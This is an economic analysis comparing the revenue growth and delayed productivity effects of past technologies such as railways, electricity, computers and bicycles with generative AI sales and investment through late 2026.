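Most of the boom technologies look narrow on this evidence, and an observer at the time could have seen that. Nuclear power was the hardest to judge. Electricity has many uses, but a kilowatt-hour from a reactor is the same as one from a coal plant, so a reactor could help electricity users only by making power cheaper. In 1966 nobody could measure whether it did, because none of the large plants that utilities were ordering had started operating.

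Who is inventing, and for what purpose, matters more than the number of inventions, so patent counts would have misled an observer of bicycles. British inventors took out 4,269 patents relating to cycles and tyres in 1896, nearly 15 per cent of the national total, but these were improvements to the bicycle. Electric motors, by contrast, led factory owners to redesign their buildings.

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that investors in a new technology at first face risks that affect only its makers. If the whole economy adopts the technology, those risks affect everyone, and the makers' shares should start to move with the rest of the market. Quinn tested this on cycle shares by measuring their beta, which is how much they tend to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. He compared them with 30 of the largest British companies. With daily prices, beta was never distinguishable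 from zero. With monthly prices, it rose above zero only briefly, in 1898 and 1903. Investors seem not to have connected the fortunes of bicycle makers with those of the wider economy, even at the peak. But thin trading can also push a measured beta towards zero, because the price of a rarely traded share reacts late, though monthly prices reduce that problem.

Electricity shows that the signs can mislead. In 1885 it had essentially one use, as bicycles did, and suppliers still earned most of their money from lighting in 1902. An observer who rejected every technology with a single use in its third year would have rejected electricity. Unlike any of the five booms, electricity had both customers who paid every month and a technology that was improving quickly, but a rule drawn from six cases could easily fail on a seventh.

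Smartphones would have met all four criteria by 2010. People used them for many purposes, from maps to banking, replaced them every few years with better models, and could choose from hundreds of thousands of apps written by outside developers. But American productivity growth was slow for most of the following decade, so these criteria are a better guide to whether a technology will spread than to when output per hour will rise.

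## What the cases have in common and where they differ

British railway revenue reached 1 per cent of GDP thirteen years after the first major line opened. American electricity suppliers and the makers of computers and software each took about four decades to reach that share. The table lists these dates with those for the other cases. Revenue means what customers paid for the technology itself, such as fares and freight charges, electricity bills, or internet access and advertising. Dates marked "about" are interpolations or rough estimates and could be wrong by several years. The productivity columns refer to the period when, according to growth accountants, the technology made its largest contribution to national labour productivity growth.

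| Technology | First sale | Revenue 0.1% of GDP | Revenue 1% of GDP | Main productivity effect begins | Lag (years) | Size (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 1830 | by 1835 | 1843 | 1850 | 20 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, US | 1882 | 1890s | about 1920 | 1919 | 37 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Computers and software, US | 1951 | about 1965 | about 1992 | 1995 | 44 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Internet, US | 1995 | about 1998 | about 2017 | not separable from computers | – | – |
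| Cloud computing, world | 2006 | about 2019 | not reached | none found | – | – |
| Smartphones, world | 2007 | about 2010 | not reached | none found | – | – |
| Bicycles, Britain | 1885 | about 1890 | not reached | none found | – | – |
| Nuclear power, US | 1957 | about 1974 | not reached | none found | – | – |
| Plank roads, US | 1846 | not reached | not reached | none found | – | – |
| Citizens' band radio, US | 1958 | not reached | not reached | none found | – | – |
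| Groupon, US | 2008 | not reached | not reached | none found | – | – |

The figure for computers includes communications equipment. About 0.65 points of it predated 1995, so the acceleration was a little under one point.

Only three of these technologies have a measured effect on national productivity. All three effects became large within about seven years of revenue reaching 1 per cent of GDP. Growth accounting implies some connection between revenue and productivity, but electricity raised productivity mostly among its customers rather than its suppliers. The match for computers also depends on counting software, because spending on hardware was only 0.7 per cent of GDP in 1993. Three matches noticed afterwards are weak evidence for a threshold. Revenue above 1 per cent of GDP also does not show that something is a general-purpose technology, since American restaurants sell far more than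 that.

In all three cases, revenue growth also slowed some years before the technology made its largest contribution to the economy. An industry's percentage growth usually falls as it gets bigger, while its economic contribution depends on its size and on what customers do with the product. Sales of bicycles and CB radios, by contrast, fell by more than half. A forecaster might reasonably treat slower growth as uninformative and a fall in sales as a bad sign, although IT spending also fell after 2000 while productivity kept growing.

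### Fast or slow, wide or narrow

We classify a case's early revenue as fast if it reached 0.1 per cent of GDP within ten years of the first sale, and its impact as wide if economists have measured a large effect on national output or on trade.

| | Wide impact | Narrow impact, or no national effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early revenue | Railways; the internet, counted from 1995 | Bicycles; smartphones |
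| Slow early revenue | Electricity; computers; container shipping; the internet, counted from 1969 | Nuclear power; cloud computing so far; plank roads; CB radio; Groupon |

Container shipping is the clearest case of small sales and a large effect. The first voyage, from Newark to Houston in 1956, cut the cost of loading cargo from nearly $6 a ton to about 16 cents. In 1968 Sea-Land, the company behind it, probably had revenue of less than 0.05 per cent of American GDP. Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller compared trade in goods that fit into containers with trade in goods that do not, as countries opened container ports between 1962 and 1990. An early version of their paper estimated that containers raised trade between industrialised countries by 790 per cent over twenty years. The full figure is hard to believe, because countries that built container ports were opening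 their economies in other ways too. It also measures only trade, and the gain in output per hour must have been far smaller.

The internet appears twice because its starting date is a matter of choice. Its ancestor, the ARPANET, began in 1969, and for two decades governments and universities paid for the network and mostly kept commercial traffic off it. In 1993 sales of internet access were probably under $0.1 billion, or about 0.001 per cent of American GDP, so revenue that year was a poor guide to the internet's later importance. The evidence for placing it in the "wide" column is weaker than for electricity. Czernich, Falck and colleagues estimated in 2011 that ten more broadband subscriptions per hundred people raised a country's annual growth by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, but Syverson found that the later slowdown was neither milder nor worse in countries with more broadband.

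Every cell of the table contains at least one case, so fast early revenue is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wide impact. The sorting supports little beyond that, partly because it depends on the definition of "fast". Plank roads, CB radio and Groupon all grew very quickly but stayed tiny. If "fast" were defined by growth rate, these three would count as fast, and the share of fast technologies with a wide impact would drop from two in four to two in seven.

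Neither fraction can be read as a probability, because the cases were chosen by outcome. The railways and the internet are included because they became important, and the bicycle boom because it collapsed. Suppose a hundred technologies had fast early sales and ten of them changed the economy. If historians wrote about all ten but only five of the other ninety, their readers would count ten successes in fifteen cases and estimate the success rate at two in three, when it was one in ten. Even if the four fast cases were a random sample, two successes in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The cases are also not independent, because the same fall in chip prices drove much of the growth of computers, the internet, cloud services and smartphones.

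### Studies of many technologies

Larger samples should help if researchers choose them without regard to the outcome. Goldfarb and Kirsch took their 58 innovations, which appeared between 1850 and 1970, from the literature on long waves, the slow cycles in growth that some economists attribute to clusters of inventions. They included technologies that had not caused a bubble because, they argue, the usual approach of studying only bubbles cannot show what causes them. Lasers, freon and FM radio became large businesses without a bubble, whereas aircraft and broadcast radio had one. Their list is still biased, because it contains only innovations that scholars already thought important.

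*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) found bubbles in 37 of 51 major innovations. William Gildea, in a study summarised by Warren and Gildea, went through nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required heavy physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. The summary gives no rule for choosing the technologies, and Gildea could count only booms that were noticeable.

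Deutsche Bank's research institute chose 19 technologies that it considers transformative, from railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. The press accounts again give no selection rule. According to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), 8 of the 18 completed cases had a "shakeout", a steep fall in share prices together with companies leaving the industry. Nearly all of the eight also needed a trigger such as a recession or a credit squeeze. The bank measures time from "take-off", which newmoney's *Deutsche Bank* describes as the point when the market sees a possible commercial turning point. Dating take-off therefore requires a judgement about investors' perceptions, and the date can be decades after the first sale.

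Shares linked to seven computing-related technologies, from mainframes to smartphones, typically beat the market in each of the first five years, peaked relative to the market 5.42 years after take-off, and had lost half of that gain by the tenth year. Shares linked to the older, physical technologies did worse, and the median share across all the technologies did not beat the market in its first decade. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank* reports the bank's view that a fall in the shares may mean only that investors paid for the technology's benefits in advance, not that the technology is slowing.

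The three studies put the frequency of busts at 44, 73 and 75 per cent. Deutsche Bank's lower figure is probably partly due to its stricter definition, since a shakeout requires companies to disappear as well as prices to fall. The researchers tracked share prices, not revenue or productivity, so the figures do not measure how often a technology with fast-growing sales changes the economy.

The size of a crash is also not a reliable measure of a technology's economic impact. In Deutsche Bank's data, radio shares fell 97 per cent from their peak in real terms, internet shares 92 per cent and British railway shares 51 per cent. Personal computer shares fell only 12 per cent, yet computers have the largest measured effect on productivity of any technology in the first table.

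### Perez's sequence

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez identifies five "surges", each built around a cluster of technologies. In her theory, financiers pour money into the new industries during an installation period, companies overbuild, and new methods disrupt old ones. A crash follows, and then a turning point in which governments and businesses adapt their institutions. In the deployment period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and brings broad gains. The technology newsletter Stratechery quotes her as saying that installation and deployment last about three decades each.

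The theory predicts that the main productivity effect will come after the crash. The table compares her dates for the last four surges with the productivity record.

| Surge and starting date | Crash | Deployment period | Strong productivity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways, 1829 | 1847 | 1850–73 | 1850–70 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering, 1875 | 1893 | 1895–1918 | 1919–29 |
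| Oil, cars and mass production, 1908 | 1929 | 1943–74 | 1948–73 |
| Information technology, 1971 | 2000–01 | after the crash | 1995–2004 |

Railways fit Perez's theory almost exactly. So does mass production, judging by the 2.9 per cent annual growth of American labour productivity between 1948 and 1973, although that growth had many causes besides the car. Electricity does not fit, since manufacturing productivity grew slowly throughout its deployment period and sped up only when the next surge was under way. Information technology fits worst. About half of its productivity boom came before the crash, and the long expansion that should have followed lasted only until 2004. Perez has since described the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as parts of one long turning point, which would move the deployment period to the 2010s, when productivity growth was even slower. The theory becomes very hard to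 test if a turning point can last for decades.

Perez's theory fits two of the four cases, which is a reasonable result for a theory covering two centuries. But she built her sequence by studying these same surges, so the agreement is not an independent test. The phases also vary too much in length for forecasting. The crash came 18 years after the start of the railway surge and almost 30 years after the start of the computing surge. Advisor Perspectives (2025) examines the ten years after 1875, 1908 and 1971 and finds that large sell-offs do not always follow the start of a technological revolution, though they do occur in later years and decades.

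Her sequence does not help an observer distinguish a technology like the railway from one like the plank road, because both had an installation period and a crash. It is more useful as a warning that a crash is weak evidence of the final outcome.

### Four reasons why the cases differ

How much customers had to reorganise best explains the lags. Railways had the shortest lag. A merchant could send goods by rail on the day the line opened without reorganising his business, whereas buyers of motors and computers had to reorganise theirs.

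New firms may do much of this reorganising. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find that American companies that first hired employees in 1978 or later held 42 per cent of payroll jobs by 1998. In industries more exposed to automation, established firms had already lost ground by 1982. The offsetting gains at newer firms appear to have come later, but the 1998 estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. New firms supply a large share of new jobs in most periods, so the 42 per cent is not in itself an effect of computers. Still, the sequence suggests that existing customers' spending can be a poor guide to when the gains will come, because some of the businesses that will use a technology best may not exist yet.

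Much of the gap between a technology's sales and its impact depends on whether the revenue is new spending or replaces old spending. Third-class rail fares were largely new spending, whereas mobile advertising mostly replaced older kinds. Replacement can still have a large impact, as it did when container lines took over freight from ordinary ships. The impact depends on how much cheaper the replacement is and whether customers do something new with the saving. Containers made it worthwhile to manufacture goods in one country for sale in another, but an advertisement on a phone does much the same job as one on paper.

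The cases also differ in how demand responded to lower prices. British rail travel and, before 1989, American business computing grew enough to raise total spending as prices fell, but after 2000 growth in computing was no longer enough to do so. Sellers of bicycles and CB radios ran out of first-time buyers. Deutsche Bank likewise attributes the modest declines in smartphone and personal computer shares mainly to saturated demand, according to Teleborsa. Nuclear power's costs rose, so its history doesn't show how demand would have responded to falling prices.

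An industry's size relative to GDP limits how much it can add directly to growth. IT equipment manufacturing in the late 1990s still added about four times as much to annual growth as efficiency gains on British railways did in 1850–70, because productivity in semiconductors was rising more than ten times as fast as on the railways. Electricity suppliers and American phone makers were too small to add much directly, though an industry's size does not limit how much its customers gain.

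Each of these explanations is plausible, but three successful cases are too few to separate them. The railways were large, sold a good deal of new travel, faced responsive demand and needed little reorganisation by their customers, so crediting their short lag to any one of these features would be a guess.

### Have the lags become shorter?

The lag in the first table grew from 20 years for railways to 37 for electricity and 44 for computers. The lag looks quite different when measured from other starting dates.

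| Years until the main productivity effect | From an invention | From first sale | From early diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | 81 (Watt's patent, 1769) | 74 (1776) | – |
| Railways | 46 (Trevithick's locomotive, 1804) | 20 (1830) | – |
| Electricity | 40 (Edison's lamp, 1879) | 37 (1882) | 25 (1894) |
| Computers | 48 (transistor, 1947) | 44 (1951) | 24 (1971) or 18 (1977) |

The dates 1894 and 1971 come from Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared only electricity and information technology, which they chose as standard examples of general-purpose technologies. They start each era when the technology had reached 1 per cent of use in the median industry. By that rule, the two lags are almost identical. Esposito and Zhang date computing from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, which cuts the lag to 18 years. A 2026 speech published by BIS, the Bank for International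 Settlements, makes nearly the same choice, placing the IT boom more than twenty years after the first personal computers. By the same principle, electricity should be dated from the first cheap motors instead of Pearl Street, which would also shorten its lag.

The 1 per cent rule is the fairest way to date the start of each technology because it applies the same test to both, but an observer can't use it until industries have reported how much of the technology they use. The first sale is easier to date, but it puts the start of computing at the $1 million UNIVAC, although computers had most of their effect through machines that cost a thousandth as much.

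The length of each lag also depends on the end date chosen. Railways were already adding 0.16 percentage points a year to British growth in 1830–50, and industries near American hydroelectric plants were pulling ahead by 1900. Ending each lag at the first detectable gain would shorten them all, railways' the most.

The evidence that adoption has become faster is much better. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average (47 in an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn 2008), and that newer technologies spread faster than old ones. Their method relies on the observation that graphs of a technology's use have roughly the same shape in every country, shifted sideways and up or down. If telephone use in one country follows the same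 curve as in another but thirty years later, their adoption lags differ by thirty years.

The 15 technologies come from a data set that, according to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, covers 104. It includes only technologies that many governments or trade bodies counted and whose records survive, which favours successes such as railways, telephones and electricity over failures like the plank road. The 45 years measure how long a technology took to reach the average country, rich or poor, not how long it took to raise productivity where it was already in use, so their similarity to the computer's 44 is a coincidence.

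The gap between countries in technology adoption has narrowed a great deal. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) gives mean adoption lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles, dated to 1779, and 110 years for steam-era ships. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as their use of earlier ones. They also found that use does not follow an S-shaped logistic curve when it is measured by how much people use a technology as well as how many have it. Forecasts of saturation dates based on fitting such a curve to early sales are therefore weakly supported.

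Faster arrival has not brought equally heavy use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and separates how late each technology arrived from how intensively each country used it. Poor countries caught up with rich ones on arrival times but fell further behind on intensity, and the gap in intensity accounts for the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century. Arrival and intensive use can also differ within a country, as when many early electric motors in factories only turned the old drive shafts.

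## AI revenue since 2022 beside the earlier cases

OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, the year it released its chatbot ChatGPT. By August 2026, OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, had a combined run rate of $105 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Unusually, their percentage growth rose as they got bigger. Their run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 over a full year.

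Together they sell most of the world's generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that the whole market had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. World GDP in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so spending on generative AI was running at about 0.15 per cent of that.

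### Run rates and booked revenue

Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026, before selling shares to the public. The table compares its booked revenue with its run rates. The annual figures come from *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express), and the latest quarterly figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Period | Booked revenue ($ billion) | Booked revenue at an annual rate | Run rate near the end of the period ($ billion) |
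|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 19 | over 27 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 46 | 47 (late May) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 68 | 71 |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about twice the revenue it had booked during the year. If the run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion, it would have ended the year at nearly 2.5 times booked revenue, so growth must have been faster early in the year than late. Epoch AI found weak evidence of the same slowdown in press reports and dated it to July 2025. Run rate and annualized booked revenue are usually closer over a single quarter, because sales have less time to grow. The run rates seem to have reflected current sales accurately.

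OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that this figure comes from the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified it, but OpenAI has not filed it with a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic together booked about $17.7 billion in 2025, or 0.015 per cent of world GDP. Using their run rate at the end of the year would have given 0.025 per cent.

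The companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a service such as AWS, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part that the provider passes on. Groupon's accounts raised the same question of gross versus net revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says Anthropic's method inflates its figures, which is fair when comparing it with OpenAI. However, the full price is the better measure of an industry's weight in the economy, and OpenAI's figures are too low for that purpose, provided nobody counts the provider's share again as cloud revenue.

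Much of the revenue comes from established companies. More than half of the Fortune 500 spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and the number of customers at that level rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. These customers are a sounder base than dot-com advertising had. But Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Daily Sabah points out that Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it. Like the equipment makers' loans of the 1990s, this arrangement mainly raises the suppliers' sales, not Anthropic's.

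### The same age, a different growth rate

The table shows how large each earlier technology was at about the same age, or at the earliest date with usable figures. The growth rates are rough calculations.

| Technology | Years after first sale | Revenue as % of GDP | Annual growth around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain, 1835 | 5 | 0.2 | 36% |
| Electricity, US, 1902 | 20 | 0.4 | 15% |
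| Computers, US, 1960 | 9 | 0.04 | 31% |
| Internet, US, 2000 | 5 | 0.3 | 76% (advertising only) |
| Cloud computing, world, 2015 | 9 | 0.03 | 70% (AWS only) |
| Smartphones, world, 2010 | 3 | 0.1 | 36% (units sold) |
| Generative AI, world, June 2026 | 3.5 | 0.15 | over 300% (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025) |

Generative AI revenue is not unusually large relative to the economy for a technology of its age. Smartphones were nearly as big after three years, and railways and the internet were bigger after five. The comparison slightly understates AI's size, because the railway and internet figures are shares of one rich country's GDP rather than world GDP. If Americans account for half of AI sales, they are spending roughly 0.3 per cent of American GDP on it, about the same share as they spent on the internet in 2000.

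AI's growth rate is much more unusual. No other row of the table shows sales doubling within a year. An industry that quadruples its sales each year grows from a negligible share of the economy to a noticeable one in two or three years, while railways took eight years to go from 0.2 to 1 per cent of GDP.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, though 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply sales almost fivefold in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so customers' use grew faster than their spending. Monthly figures are too erratic to show a trend. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9 per cent in the two months to the end of September, then by 14 per cent in October, when it reached $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B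 To $81B*.

### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. The table repeats it from the market's run rate of $175 billion and adds slower growth rates for comparison, including 26 per cent a year, the rate at which Google grew from $10 billion to $100 billion. American railways earned about 8 per cent of GDP in 1890, the largest share in any of the earlier cases.

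| Annual growth | Years to 1% of current world GDP | Years to 8% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Doubling | 2.8 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 9.8 | 16 |
| 26% | 8.3 | 17 | 28 |

For AI revenue to keep tripling, customers would soon need to pay for AI out of much larger budgets. If software were 4 per cent of GDP worldwide, as it is in some economies, AI revenue would equal the whole software industry after three years. After that, most of the extra money would have to come from what firms now pay their employees, or from much faster economic growth. Revenue as large as the present world economy would almost certainly require a bigger economy, because people would still be buying food and houses. You and Bye similarly conclude that within six years, either growth slows or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

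New uses would also have to keep appearing. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough in late 2025 for many firms to rely on them. ChatGPT similarly helped multiply OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth settled at threefold in 2024. If each such step produces one burst of growth, future revenue growth depends on how many steps remain, which is unknown.

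Revenue growth from earlier technologies slowed at quite small shares of GDP, from about 0.5 per cent for American electricity suppliers to 2.4 per cent for British railways, with bicycles and computers in between. AI revenue has not yet reached that range. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 0.5 per cent of world GDP in the second half of 2027 and 2.5 per cent in early 2029.

AI would still become a very large industry if its revenue growth slowed gradually. If revenue tripled in the next year, doubled in the year after, and then grew by 50 per cent and 25 per cent in the following two years, it would be nearly $2 trillion in mid-2030, or 1.7 per cent of current world GDP.

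Forecasts of a slowdown in 2026 were too cautious, including the companies' own. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times that year and Anthropic for 4 times or less, but Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months. The companies may have deliberately kept their forecasts modest, and one surprising year does not make the next one more predictable.

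### Investment compared with the railways

Companies are buying computing capacity in anticipation of revenue they do not yet have. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projects American AI investment of about $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.2 per cent of GDP a year, according to The Indian Express. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, attributes what appears to be the same projection to a Brookings paper and compares it with 2.24 per cent for American railways. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* puts the railway peak at 2.6 per cent, in 1854.

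At 3.2 per cent, AI spending would take a larger share of the American economy than railways did, but less than half the 7.3 per cent of its economy that Britain spent on railways at the height of the Railway Mania. The accountancy firm PwC says AI spending "dwarfs" both the railway and dot-com booms even after adjusting for inflation. That comparison is weaker because today's economy is so much larger. Most of the 3.2 per cent is projected spending that has not happened yet.

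AI revenue is about as far behind investment as railway revenue was in the Mania. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026. The June revenue run rate was 23 per cent of that, while British railway receipts in 1848 were 22 per cent of the previous year's investment. But AI chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas railway embankments last for generations, so AI investment has much less time to pay for itself.

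Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI sector needs annual revenue of about $3.55 trillion by 2032 to earn a 10 per cent return. Starting from $175 billion in mid-2026, revenue would have to grow by about 65 per cent a year for six years. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue must grow at almost the same rate, 64 per cent a year, to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to build in the next two years. They also estimate that revenue already covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of data centres now in service, which was not true of most telecom networks in 2000.

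AI revenue growth could therefore slow a great deal and still pay for the buildings, but it could not slow to AWS's 20 per cent. Anthropic's own commitments are less demanding in the near term. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, and about half of that falls due by the end of 2030, an average of just over $100 billion a year. Its revenue run rate in October was already $81 billion. However, that revenue must also cover its other costs, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter.

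Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a modest shortfall in demand could cause much larger losses because lenders have financed so much of the construction. Wang and Chen think profits support the large chipmakers' share prices, but see more risk among application start-ups and speculative data centres.

### Productivity evidence in 2026

Growth accounting gives a rough idea of what AI developers could already be adding directly. Nearly all the large sellers are American, and a Domar weight counts exports, so $175 billion of sales would be about 0.55 per cent of American GDP. If AI developers' total factor productivity were growing by 45 per cent a year, as chipmakers' did in the late 1990s, they would add

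0.0055 × 45 = about 0.25 percentage points a year

That is large for such a young industry, and about a quarter of the standard for economy-wide impact. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the improvement comes from better chips that other firms make. It could be too low if AI developers are improving even faster than chipmakers did. Before 2026 the weight was too small for any direct effect to show up in national statistics.

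Any larger effect has to come from the firms that use AI, and there is little evidence of one so far. JPMorgan wrote in August 2026 that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive", according to The Indian Express. The bank estimated that productivity would have to grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year for a decade to justify the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75 per cent. American productivity growth has improved in the 2020s, but the improvement began before most firms used generative AI.

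The White House chapter is more confident. It estimates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and concludes that this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, such as Acemoglu's 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. The two figures are not comparable, because building data centres adds to GDP only during construction, as laying track did in 1847, whereas Acemoglu was estimating a lasting gain from using AI. GDP also excludes the value of imported chips. The chapter is more convincing when it calls total factor productivity a lagging indicator and the output of AI firms an early one, although early sales of electricity and computers were a poor guide to when those technologies would transform the economy.

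In a 2026 review, Baily and colleagues found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology and that it makes research more efficient. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity but think its size and timing are very uncertain. The adoption surveys they cite explain some of the uncertainty. The Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, while McKinsey reported 88 per cent in November 2025, because its respondents were mostly large companies. Half of American workers told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it every day.

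They also raise a problem for any attempt to detect AI's effect on productivity. Earlier digital technology, including older forms of machine learning, already contributes to current productivity growth. If that contribution is fading, generative AI has to replace it before growth rises at all, so AI could have a real effect without any visible change in the trend.

### Whether AI is like the earlier cases

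The argument for the analogy is that most firms still have to reorganise. Baily and colleagues note that earlier AI systems needed teams from across a company and data that its departments did not usually share. Firms that were digital from the start adopted them first, because they had the least to change. Use of generative AI is also uneven. Occupations that employ 87.6 per cent of American workers account for no more than their proportionate share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, while programmers and scientists use them far more.

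Programming was an easy place for AI to start because programmers already work on computers and can test the result immediately. Coding resembles electric lighting in 1902, a profitable use that required customers to change very little. If the comparison is right, we can infer little from coding's fast revenue growth about how quickly hospitals or builders will get value from AI. Diane Coyle, of Cambridge University, says past revolutionary technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to affect productivity. Measured productivity could even dip first, as in the J-curve.

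One reason to doubt the analogy is that AI may do some of the reorganising. An AI agent can write the software that links a firm's old systems, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. A large part of complementary investment is work of this kind, so AI could make it much cheaper and faster.

Anthropic presents itself as an example. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Over the last year, revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. But more code does not necessarily mean more output, and the revenue figure mostly reflects a boom in demand that Anthropic served by buying far more computing. Anthropic is also a young software company with no old plant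 to replace. Baily and colleagues found that regulation, skill shortages and high costs were holding back adoption elsewhere, and an agent that writes good code does little about regulation.

AI might also substitute directly for workers, which would give it a much larger market than equipment budgets. Firms would not need to redesign a job around the technology if it could do the job itself. Researchers at Stanford University found in August 2026 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower in exposed occupations than in jobs that are hard for AI to do. But Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, compared industries up to early 2026 and found that those more exposed to language models were neither creating nor losing jobs at an unusual rate. Their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but we would also see it if AI had no effect on payrolls.

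Both findings can be true, since a firm can hire fewer beginners without shrinking. So far they show only limited substitution of workers, not the wholesale replacement that the extrapolation would need. The White House chapter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that growth would reach 45 per cent a year if machines could do everything people do. Under Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument, growth would be far lower if even a few essential tasks still needed people, so how much is left for people to do matters more than how much AI can do.

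The strongest objection to using earlier technologies as a guide is that AI may speed up its own improvement. Some feedback is normal, since steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them and engineers use computers to design better chips. But people did nearly all the inventing in those cases. If AI did much of it, better models would bring in more revenue, which would buy more computing and produce better models sooner. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind has called this prospect a "key part of the investment thesis", but that is not evidence that it is happening.

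A strong feedback loop should speed up revenue growth as the industry gets larger. Combined growth at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up in 2025 and early 2026, but the arrival of good coding agents explains that equally well. You and Bye note that the two firms' run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but caution that the figures are too uncertain to take literally. Anthropic's growth then fell by two-thirds in the third quarter, when 90 per cent of its new code came from its own models.
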